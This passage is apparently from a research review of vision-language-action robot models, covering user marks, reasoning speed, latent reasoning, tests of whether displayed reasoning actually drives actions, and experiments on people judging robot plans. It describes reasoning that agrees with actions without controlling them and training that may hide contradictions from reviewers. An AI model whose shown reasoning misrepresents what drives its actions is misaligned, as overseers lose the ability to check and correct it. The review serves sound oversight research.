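Ling, Lian and colleagues (May 2026), in *Guide, Think, Act*, present GTA-VLA, a system that lets the user mark the camera image before the model reasons about the task. The user can tap a point, draw a box or sketch a trace, and the system adds the mark's coordinates to the instruction. The model then follows a fixed order: it splits the task into subtasks, picks out target regions and places to grasp in the image, and sketches a rough path for the gripper.

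If the owner taps the blue mug, the target region and the path should both move to it. The owner could check whether they did if the robot paused before moving its arm. MolmoAct doesn't allow this second check, because a drawn line bypasses its reasoning.

GTA-VLA's action module receives fresh camera images and the internal states the network had when it generated the text on the screen. The module doesn't use the text itself, so changing "white" to "blue" on the tablet would do nothing on its own, and the owner has to use a mark instead.

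Researchers tested GTA-VLA in simulation after changing the lighting, moving the camera, rewording the instruction or swapping the objects. It succeeded in 61.4% of these runs on average, compared with 52.3% for the best competing model. With a moved camera, it scored 39.6% against 27.1%, and with unfamiliar objects, 58.3% against 36.2%. It had no marks from a user in any of these runs, so the gains come from the system itself and not from correction.

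The second set concerns ambiguous scenes, where the researchers did add marks. The baseline was the same model with a detailed written instruction.

| What made the scene ambiguous | Words only | With a point | With a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar toy | 12.5% | 33.3% | 54.1% |
| Unfamiliar fruit | 41.6% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| Unfamiliar tool | 29.2% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| Similar object in another colour | 45.8% | 58.3% | 41.6% |
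| Similar object in another position | 29.2% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The two-mug example belongs in the fourth row, where a point raised success by 12.5 percentage points and a box lowered it slightly. The drop may be noise, but Ling and colleagues note that a box can also take in neighbouring objects. A hurried owner who drew a loose box around the blue mug might include part of the white one.

Traces helped less, raising success from 27.8% to 30.5% on tasks that involved avoiding obstacles or following a constrained path. The researchers built each trace by interpolating in a straight line from the gripper to the target, which doesn't lead around an obstacle. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a sensible hand-drawn detour would work.

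### Who noticed the fault

In the batch tests of ambiguous scenes, GTA-VLA's marks were oracle corrections from the simulator, which has the right object's location. These tests show that the model can use a correct mark, but not that a person would have realised it needed one.

| Test | Who decided that a correction was needed | Who supplied it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT, hard tasks | A human operator, during the run | The operator, with ChatGPT rewriting the reasoning | 32%, then up "by 48%" |
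| MolmoAct, reworded instruction | The test design | Ten participants | Average score of about 42% |
| MolmoAct, drawn path | The test design | Not stated | Average score of 75% |
| GTA-VLA, unfamiliar objects, box | The test design | The simulator | 27.8% to 56.9% |
| GTA-VLA, similar objects, point | The test design | The simulator | 37.5% to 54.2% |

Only the first row required a person to notice anything. GTA-VLA can also take marks from a user during a task, and the team tested this system on a real arm with four picking tasks. They report that points helped most with unfamiliar objects and with several similar candidates. In interactive use, however, the user must notice that something has gone wrong. Ling and colleagues leave automatic triggers, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty, to future work. Studies of SHRIMP and PerceptTwin, covered in a later section, bear more directly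 on how people judge a plan.

Oracle results are still useful as a rough upper limit. With unfamiliar objects, correct boxes cut GTA-VLA's failure rate from 72.2% to 43.1%, removing about 40% of the failures. With similar objects, correct points removed about 27%. An owner using this system who noticed every problem and always marked the right object could expect gains of roughly this size, and one who noticed half the problems would presumably get about half the gain. The remaining failures happened even though the robot had the right target, much like those that remained when researchers gave RoboGround perfect masks.

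This limit applies to finishing the task. If the owner mainly wants to avoid damage, a stop button can do better, because stopping can prevent damage even when the robot can't finish the task.

### Written reasoning is slow

A robot arm needs new commands constantly, and generating text delays them. ECoT outputs 350 tokens (short pieces of text or numbers) for each action, while the base model behind it outputs 7. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured about 5 seconds per step for ECoT on a single graphics card.

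In ordinary prose, 350 tokens would be about 250 words, which most people need around a minute to read. Even this slow robot therefore produces reasoning much faster than anyone can check it. Drawing the coordinates as boxes would leave people less to read.

Duan and colleagues found that 91.6% of the plan's content stayed the same from one step to the next. Their method keeps the text from the previous step and generates all the new pieces at once, so the new subtask, for example, builds on the previous step's plan. A faster version outputs the action from whatever text is in memory and updates the text in the background, so the action doesn't wait for the reasoning.

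| Version, in simulation | Time per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 5.0 s | 70.3% |
| ECoT, plan and subtask updated every 5 steps | 3.5 s | 66.5% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.2 s | 80.0% |
| Fast ECoT, updated in the background | 0.7 s | 77.5% |

GTA-VLA divides the work in a similar way. Its reasoning module runs slowly, and the action module keeps using the latest internal states until new ones arrive.

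When a plan rarely changes, reusing it has a clear benefit for a checkpoint, because the robot could ask for approval once and ask again only after a change. Designers would have to define "change" carefully, because replacing "blue" with "white" alters only one word of a long plan.

The drawback is that the text on the screen can be out of date. Suppose the guest picks up the white mug and puts it down where the blue one was. The background version of Fast ECoT may keep acting for a moment on text that describes the old arrangement. On tests that varied the layout of objects, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary version, and Duan and colleagues suspect this kind of delay is the reason. It also scored lower on their measure of faithfulness, which the next section explains.

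Corrections also have timing problems. In GTA-VLA, a mark that a user adds partway through a task affects the arm only after the slow module runs again, so the user may need to stop the arm first. In the ECoT experiment, the robot kept the corrected reasoning for five steps and then went back to generating its own. If it still mistook the hammer for a screwdriver, it could repeat the original mistake.

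### Reasoning in a form that people can't read

Another way to save time is to stop writing the reasoning out. *ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in this direction. Its large model still produces written reasoning, but it passes the plan to the action model as a compact set of internal numbers, or vectors, that guides many movements. The arm follows these vectors rather than the text a person can read, so editing the text could affect the arm only if the system then recomputed the vectors.

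Its successor, *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), replaced about 250 tokens of reasoning text with about six vectors and cut the delay by up to 89.3%. An additional language model can translate the vectors into words, but the robot doesn't need this translation to act. The team acknowledges that the translation can contain hallucinations, meaning plausible text that is wrong. An owner might read "pick up the blue mug" while the arm reaches for the white one. Correcting the sentence wouldn't change what the arm does, so this is another pseudo-option.

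Fast-ThinkAct predicts a few points along the gripper's path, which a screen could show. The points come from the same internal states that guide the action model, so they are probably a better warning sign than the translated text. But dragging a point on the screen wouldn't change those states, so the owner could stop the arm but not redirect it.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is the wrong medium for a robot's reasoning, because a sentence like "first finish subtask 1, then subtask 2" covers many movements and gives little guidance about the next one. Their model reasons in vectors that it never decodes into text. They call this reasoning "verifiable", by which they mean that a second copy of the model can use the vectors to predict the right actions, not that a person can check them. They report that the model's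 average subtask success on two real robots was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5, a strong VLA model.

Their point about language is reasonable for control. For review, though, coarse language is an advantage, because people can check "pick up the white mug" but not a hundred small movements. Ling and colleagues make the related objection that compressed reasoning may be harder to inspect and steer in detail.

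MolmoAct has changed in the same way. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning in systems like the original MolmoAct makes robots too slow to react to what they see. Their new reasoning version outputs only a depth map before it acts, but no path, and recalculates only the parts of the map where the image has changed. The map, a grid of 10 by 10 cells, could show that the robot had misjudged a distance, but would be unlikely to show that it had chosen the wrong mug.

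It's also unclear how much the arm depends on that depth map. Fang and colleagues put a gate between the map and the action module. The gate's strength is σ(w·c + b), where c summarises the rest of the input and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The last phase of training starts with b = −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.02, so the map has almost no influence at first and gains more only if that improves the actions. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the version with the map succeeded 98.1% of the time, and the version without it 97.2%.

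That small gap matters to anyone who hopes to review a robot's reasoning. In 2024, ECoT's text raised success by 22 to 34 percentage points, so designers had a good reason to include it even if nobody read it. The 2026 comparison used easier tasks that left little room for improvement, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But if robots can do nearly as well without readable reasoning, or better with vectors, designers will need another reason to accept the delay that readable text adds.

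A compromise is a hierarchical design in which a short symbolic plan lists the steps and an unreadable controller carries them out. The owner could still notice steps in the wrong order, and could notice the wrong mug if the plan named it. The controller would choose the route past the jar internally, so no display would show that collision in advance.

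## Model tests: does the displayed content determine the action?

A person can approve a correct plan and still get the wrong action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the example of a robot arm that has to put soup and butter in a basket. Its written plan correctly names the soup as the next object, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. The part of the network that produces movements may not have used the plan, or it may have used the plan and moved badly. Correcting the plan helps only in the second case, and only as far as the arm can carry out the corrected plan.

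### Correct plans, wrong movements

Wu and colleagues trained a VLA model to list all the steps of a task, the steps it had completed and the next step. On ten simulated tasks like those in its training data, the plans were 100% correct, but the robot completed about 92% of 500 runs. A person reviewing the plans would therefore have found nothing to correct in the failed runs.

Their method, SEAL, checks possible movements against the plan before the robot makes them:

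1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator plays each sequence out.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares images from before and after with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Success rose from 86% to 95% with reworded instructions, from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar tasks, and from 25% to 45% with a new background and camera position. But SEAL can't select a movement the model never proposes, and it succeeded only 4% of the time on two of the 13 new combinations. The tests gave SEAL an exact preview from the simulator, whereas a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings. Each check by GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds.

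SEAL compares the outcome with the plan, not with what the owner wants. If the plan names the guest's white mug, SEAL makes the arm more likely to fetch it. This makes reviewing the plan more worthwhile, because the arm is more likely to do what the reviewer approves.

Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between plan and outcome a lack of faithfulness, which is a broader definition than the one in section 1. If an arm reaches for the soup because the plan names it but then drops the soup, it fails their test even though the plan determined the movement.

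### Reasoning can help without being faithful

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from reasoning that is faithful in the narrower sense of section 1. ECoT's rise from 44% to 66% success is evidence that its reasoning was functional, but it doesn't show that the arm followed the text.

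Reasoning can help a robot even if it makes little use of the text when it acts, because learning to write about objects and positions can improve the internal features that its network also uses for movement. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps when it shapes these features in training, not simply because it is longer or more explicit. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If a robot mistakenly writes "white mug" and therefore grabs the white mug, its owner can see the mistake and has a good chance of fixing it by editing the text.

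Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between better reasoning and better driving in Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a sentence of reasoning before it outputs a path. They compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' sentences differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the expert driver's.

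Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the newer version also had the better sentence. But paths also improved where neither sentence fitted the scene, and where the older version's was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems fair for 200 samples spread over several categories. They didn't edit any sentences in this comparison, so it can't show whether the path depended on them.

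### Overwriting a step

The direct test of faithfulness is to overwrite part of the reasoning and see whether the action follows. Suppose a driving model receives an observation o and writes a description of the scene z₁, a reason for its next move z₂ and a decision z₃, such as "keep lane". It then outputs a path a. For an overwritten reason z₂′, the condition that Foutter and colleagues set out becomes

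p(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = Σ p(z₃ | z₂′) × p(a | z₃)

The "do" means researchers put in the new reason themselves instead of letting the model write it. The sum runs over the decisions the model might write next. On the right-hand side, the new reason determines the decision, the decision determines the path, and o does not appear. If researchers overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right even if the camera image favored staying in the lane.

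Displayed text can't fully determine a robot arm's action, because an instruction like "pick up the blue mug" doesn't contain the mug's coordinates. For a checkpoint to work, the text only has to determine what it names, such as which mug the robot takes and the order of its actions, and the image can supply the rest.

### Why agreement is not enough

Overwriting is hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues train for agreement instead. They check five pairs: image and description, description and reason, reason and decision, decision and path, and reason and path. A trace (one complete run of reasoning and action) passes only if all five pairs agree.

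If the path comes from the text, the two should agree, so a mismatch counts against faithfulness. (This assumes that any influence the text has on the action comes through its meaning, and an experiment described below casts some doubt on that.) Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, because the network can produce matching text and movement separately. For example, a kitchen robot might always grab the nearest mug and write down its colour. Its text and movements would always agree, but it would still grab the same mug if someone edited the colour in the text.

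The team trained a critic called Pinocchio to score the links automatically. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the links in 40,000 traces as consistent or inconsistent, and Pinocchio, a smaller model, learned from these labels. On 100 traces, Gemini matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87% on labelled traces it hadn't trained on.

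The team then used Pinocchio to train a driving model. The reward fell as the path's error grew and rose with log c for each link, where c is the critic's probability that the link is consistent. With natural logarithms, a link rated 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.1, and one rated 0.1 lowers it by about 2.3.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the resulting traces passed all five checks, against 57.5% for a version whose reward compared its reasoning with an expert's and 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. Foutter and colleagues report these differences as faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The path error was about 4% higher than with the path-only reward.

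These gains show only that the text agrees better with the planned path. Gemini judged the final test and had also labelled the training data for the model's critic, so the test was not independent of the training. The training might also make mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch, because it removes contradictions between the text and the path that would signal a problem, without necessarily making the text determine the path.

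The team also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded appropriately, in both its reasoning and its path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three scenes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan and colleagues measured how much each part of ECoT's reasoning affects the arm. They forced the model to output an action Aᵢ after only the first i steps of its reasoning and compared it with the action A that it output after all of them:

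AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The score adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. If a simplified command changes from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 3, 1), the score is 3. A score near zero means the remaining reasoning hardly changed the action, and a higher score means the action depended more on it.

Fast ECoT scored about the same as ECoT for most steps. It scored slightly lower for the list of visible objects, which can be one step out of date. The version that updates its text in the background generally scored lower. When forced to act without any reasoning, all versions produced an action close to their final one. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because they built on a network that had first learned to act without reasoning.

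This measure shows whether removing text changes the arm's action, but not whether the arm would follow different text. Half-finished reasoning is also unusual input for the network, and that alone could change the action.

### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can slightly change a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The table gives the remaining movement as a share of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. The last column comes from unedited runs in which the reasoning mentioned left or right.

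| Model | Deleting the reasoning | Rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7% | No more than a paraphrase | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text without depending much on it. The text predicted the direction 93% of the time, but removing the text changed the path more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a rewritten decision, yet its own text predicted the direction no better than a coin toss. Some of those mismatches may come from the scoring, since a car that moves slightly left in its lane on a road that bends right still ends up to the right of where it started.

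The better model for a checkpoint depends on what the reviewer can do. A reviewer who only has a stop button needs text that predicts the action, and AutoVLA's text did this for left and right. Alpamayo-1.5 did better at changing its action when the text changed, which matters if the reviewer wants to steer by editing.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and reran three of the models. The new reasoning consistently omitted the object. In some cases, the reasoning switched from moving right to moving left, but the path stayed about the same.

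Two studies of a robot-arm model called DeepThinkVLA seem to contradict each other. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. Its ten simulated tasks all take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which task the user wants. Each row below covers 600 runs.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
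|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Taken from a run with the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the arm must have used the text's content. Success was still 38 points lower than with a correct instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points.

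*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction correct and changed only the reasoning. Over 100 runs, the same model succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 91% with reversed actions such as "release" for "grasp", 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of the differences from 86% was statistically significant. The edits changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but the changes didn't match the meaning of the edited text, and gibberish changed about as many commands as the other edits.

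In a larger set of runs, when the unedited reasoning included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved as intended in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because a robot can write "grasp the pot" while it is still moving toward the pot.

The two studies are consistent if the text matters mainly when no other input supplies the same information. Trinh and colleagues had removed the goal from every input except the text. In their earlier runs on three other sets of tasks, the scene or a correct instruction specified more of the goal, and wrong objects in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. "Put my mug in the fridge" doesn't identify the mug, so the robot's written choice might influence which mug it takes, though neither study tested a request like that.

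Karnik and colleagues also built software that detects doubtful reasoning and steers the model towards better text as it writes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in the 300 most difficult driving scenes, but the drop across all 888 scenes was not statistically significant. DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip and its next action also became much more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. Because better text improved the behaviour of only one of the two models, a designer has to test the particular robot. The text may also affect only part of the action. Alpamayo-1.5 braked more when it wrote more about braking, but its statements about left and right predicted little.

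*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar test on agents that aren't robots. Researchers gave a model reasoning from a different decision. The model then assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original action. Edits had less effect once the model strongly preferred an action. If robots work the same way, a correction early in the reasoning may have more effect than a late one.

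### Hiding parts of the input

Researchers can test a mask or an object list in a similar way, by hiding part of the scene and measuring what happens. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *See like a Robot* with SeeR-VLA, a model that receives a colour image and a map of each pixel's position in space relative to the gripper. When they hid the positions of the target object and the robot from the map but left the colour image unchanged, success on eight simulated pick-and-place tasks fell from 52.9% to 42.1%.

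Hiding any patch might disrupt a network, so two controls hid other parts of the input. Success was 51.5% when the same patch was moved to an irrelevant part of the scene and 52.5% when the same number of scattered pixels were hidden. The policy evidently used the positions of the target and the robot, but it still succeeded 42.1% of the time without them, presumably because it could find the object in the colour image.

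This kind of test could also reveal omissions. If hiding the jar changes the arm's path but the jar isn't on the kitchen robot's object list, the list is incomplete. The test doesn't show that the arm would follow a corrected mask, because hiding a target is different from pointing to another one.

### One route to the action or two

These results depend partly on what the action module receives. If the displayed representation z is its only input, it computes p(a | z), and a large enough change to z has to change the action. The masked images in *LENS* come close to this. If the module also receives the camera image o, it computes p(a | z, o) and can learn to rely on o. Most models in this section work this way, as does GTA-VLA's action module. In OmniDrive, a driving model, the part that outputs the path doesn't receive the reasoning at all, so Manalu and colleagues left the model out of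 their tests.

The second route protects the robot from mistakes in the display. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 76.5% of runs even though its reasoning named the wrong objects. Qi and Yang's 3D filter had no second route, and its success fell to 7% when the masks left out an obstacle. But the second route also lets the robot ignore the owner's correction.

Someone who stopped DeepThinkVLA each time they correctly noticed its reasoning naming the wrong object would also have raised false alarms, because about three out of four of those runs would have succeeded.

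A designer could crop the camera image to the mug the owner approved, so the arm can use the image to locate that mug but not to take a different one. The jar would again be missing from the arm's input, unless someone had thought to list it.

### What the tests leave out about people

None of these experiments measured whether a person notices a fault. The researchers chose which step to change and usually knew the right content, so their edits resemble oracle corrections. At best, the results help to estimate the chance that the display determines the action, which is one factor in the formula from section 1, and only for the kinds of fault they tested. Even a perfectly faithful display could be too long to read or too technical to understand.

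The human annotators who checked Gemini's labels come closest to reviewers. Foutter and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.48 on whether the description fitted the image, 0.53 on whether the reason followed from the description, and 0.60 on whether the path matched the decision. They judged one link at a time and didn't have to answer in real time, yet they still often disagreed. The researchers had planted inconsistencies in about half of the traces in the full dataset but don't report how many each annotator caught.

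## Experiments in which people judge robot plans and specifications

Several research groups have given people a plan, or a set of rules for a robot, and asked whether the robot would succeed, which is much like the decision a reviewer makes at a checkpoint. In most of these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count participants' mistakes. Participants knew that judging was their job, so they were probably more watchful than a robot's owner would be in a busy kitchen.

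### Rules that allow many plans

A symbolic plan fixes one sequence of actions. A *formal specification* sets rules in a logical notation instead, and the robot may do anything that obeys them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation of this kind for quantities that change over time. Two of its operators do most of the work:

- G[a,b](p) means that p is true the whole time from a to b.
- F[a,b](p) means that p is true at some moment between a and b.

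Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a rule that software had learned from data:

φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

Here φ₁ is G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ is G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ is F[473,491](y < 10.54). The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, v_y has to stay at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. If z doesn't stay below 1.69 throughout, y has to be below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491.

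Translating a rule is the easy part. It is harder to work out everything the rule permits. In the game that Siu and colleagues used for their experiment, a blue agent has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents. An invented rule for this game might be:

F[0,15](on the flag's square) ∧ G[0,30](away from the red agent)

A blue agent obeys this rule if it takes the flag and carries it home, but also if it takes the flag and stands still, which doesn't win. The kitchen rule "at some point the blue mug is in the fridge" has the same weakness, because a robot can obey it by putting the mug in and then taking it out again.

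Siu and colleagues treat a rule as valid if at least one plan obeys it and every plan that obeys it wins. Finding a few winning plans therefore doesn't prove a rule valid, because a single plan that obeys it and loses makes it invalid.

### A claim that hardly anyone had tested

Researchers who build systems on temporal logic often call it interpretable, apparently because every symbol has a defined meaning. Siu and colleagues searched a scientific literature database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words like "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none used that research to design its algorithm. None included an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret the rules.

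This was one search in one database, so it could have missed some human experiments. But zero out of 25 is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 14%.

Siu and colleagues found few human experiments, and those had tested only people with some training. In one, Bollin and a colleague tested students taking a course on specifications written in a notation called Z. The students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

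### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, mostly from a general pool of volunteers at MIT, plus some specialists in formal methods, the field that uses such notations. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each with a starting position on a grid and a rule for the blue team. MIT News (2023) paraphrased the question as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?"

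Participants chose among three answers: the rule is valid, no plan can obey it, or it allows a loss. They also rated their confidence. They earned $5 plus about 67 cents per correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

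The 45% understates how often participants made the right choice between stopping and approving. A participant who rejected a bad rule for the wrong reason received no credit, although the same person would have stopped the robot at a checkpoint. For example, a participant might have decided that no plan could obey the rule when some plans obeyed it and lost. The paper doesn't convert its results into an error detection rate.

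Participants were right more often than wrong on valid rules, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on rules that allowed a loss, by 1.12 standard deviations. This pattern is more worrying than the average accuracy. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who did this would correctly accept every valid rule, but would also accept every rule that allows both wins and losses.

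Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right, so their confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People with more familiarity tended to score better, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). If a tablet asked the owner "Are you sure?" after each approval, the reply would probably be little help in judging whether the approval was right.

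The researchers also varied the format, showing some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Participants didn't make significantly more mistakes on longer or more deeply nested rules, although there was a slight trend in that direction. All the rules were short, and MIT News quotes Siu as saying they were no longer than a paragraph.

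Judging a rule is harder than judging a plan, because the reviewer has to consider every plan the rule allows. Siu and colleagues compared their results with data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants already knew a related logic and only had to decide whether one run obeyed a rule. Those participants did better, as expected with an easier question and two possible answers. They also had more difficulty when a run broke the rule, and in one round they weren't significantly more often right than wrong about such runs.

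### Drawing the robot's path before answering

If people stop at the first winning plan, one remedy is to make them work through several examples. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, tested this using active learning, a teaching method in which learners do something with the material instead of only reading it.

The 55 participants played a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. They judged ten rules, which used the words "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols. This time they could answer only valid or invalid, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

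| Group | What participants did before answering | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | Drew three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid" | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | The same, but software rejected any path that broke the rule | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. Because the groups were small, the true effect of drawing paths with feedback could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The method may help modestly, but it took participants twice as long.

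The paths that participants drew help to explain the disappointing result. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule being tested. When a rule was invalid, participants whose paths obeyed it were more likely to give the wrong answer. Presumably they drew the three winning paths that the task required for a "valid" answer and took these as proof. Many of those who correctly answered "invalid" supported it with a losing path that broke the rule, which doesn't show that the rule is invalid.

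One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine the robot trying to get caught and check whether the rule would allow it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the reviewer.

The accuracy scores of 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second aren't directly comparable, because participants chose among three answers in the first and two in the second. If they knew the answers to some questions and guessed evenly on the rest, they would have known roughly 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. People don't guess evenly, as the first experiment showed, so these figures only put the two scores on a similar scale.

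Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people from the analysis because they had given up, including four of the 17 in the control group. The main sign of giving up in that group was spending less than a minute per question. Excluding them makes sense in a study of learning, but when people have to approve a robot's plan before it acts, these are the ones who approve it after a glance, and their decisions count as much as anyone else's.

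The bias towards approval didn't clearly reappear in the follow-up, where accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. The bias may therefore depend on the kind of rule or the number of answers.

### Accepting or rejecting a single plan

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people recruited online a task much closer to a checkpoint. A robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms. Participants saw the starting position, the goal and a numbered plan in plain English, then accepted or rejected the plan. A faulty plan might leave a ball in the wrong room, or have the robot leave a room it wasn't in.

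Participants reviewed two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, a search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

| Planner | Correct decisions out of 2 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 88% |
| Language model | 1.52 | 76% |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | 88% |
| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 69% |

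The paper interprets the first two rows as a sign that more correct planners make people better at evaluating plans, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). A simpler possible explanation for the higher score with the classical planner is that people tend to accept plans. Someone who accepts every plan would score 100% with the classical planner and 50% with the language model.

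Chen and colleagues don't report the error detection rate, but we can estimate it from these two rows. Let D be the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Both of the classical planner's plans were sound, so 2(1 − F) = 1.76 and F is 12%. If one of the language model's two plans was sound and the other faulty, then D + (1 − F) = 1.52. Assuming the same false alarm rate, D is 64%.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that people were equally suspicious of both planners. They trusted the language model less, so they may have rejected more of its sound plans. If the false alarm rate was 20%, the detection rate would be 72%. Either way, reviewers paid for accuracy and shown a faulty plan half the time seem to have missed roughly a third of the faults. The estimated rates of 64% detection and 12% false alarms are close to those of the invented reviewer in section 1.

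The row with explanations shows the only significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.020), but participants in that condition read whether the plan was correct before they made their decision. For example, they read that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. With the plain language model, participants decided before they learned the outcome, so the experiment compares people who had been given the answer with people who hadn't.

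About one in eight of the first group's decisions contradicted the answer, even though it was on the screen. Some participants may have misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention, which could also explain some mistakes in the other rows.

The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, knowing the right answer, so the explanations resemble the oracle corrections in earlier sections. A real language model that generated a faulty plan might well also generate a confident explanation of why the plan was correct, and this experiment doesn't show how people would respond to that.

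With the fourth planner, participants chose one of two steps from which the language model should rewrite the plan, then accepted or rejected the new version. Accuracy was lower than without revision, and trust after the revision was higher (4.45 on a seven-point scale, against 3.85 for the plain language model), but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may read a revised plan less critically because they expect the planner to have fixed its mistake. If so, when an owner requests changes at a checkpoint, the revised plan needs a second careful review, but the owner may feel that the problem is already solved.

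### Watching the plan in simulation

The kitchen robot's owner might spot the ordering fault more easily by watching the robot get stuck in a simulation. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) built a system that turns a robot's map of its surroundings into a simulation and runs the plan there. They then asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed.

In the baseline condition, participants watched a video showing the robot's map, a cloud of points in space, from several angles. In the other condition, they watched a video of the plan running in the simulation. Participants in both conditions had a picture of the scene.

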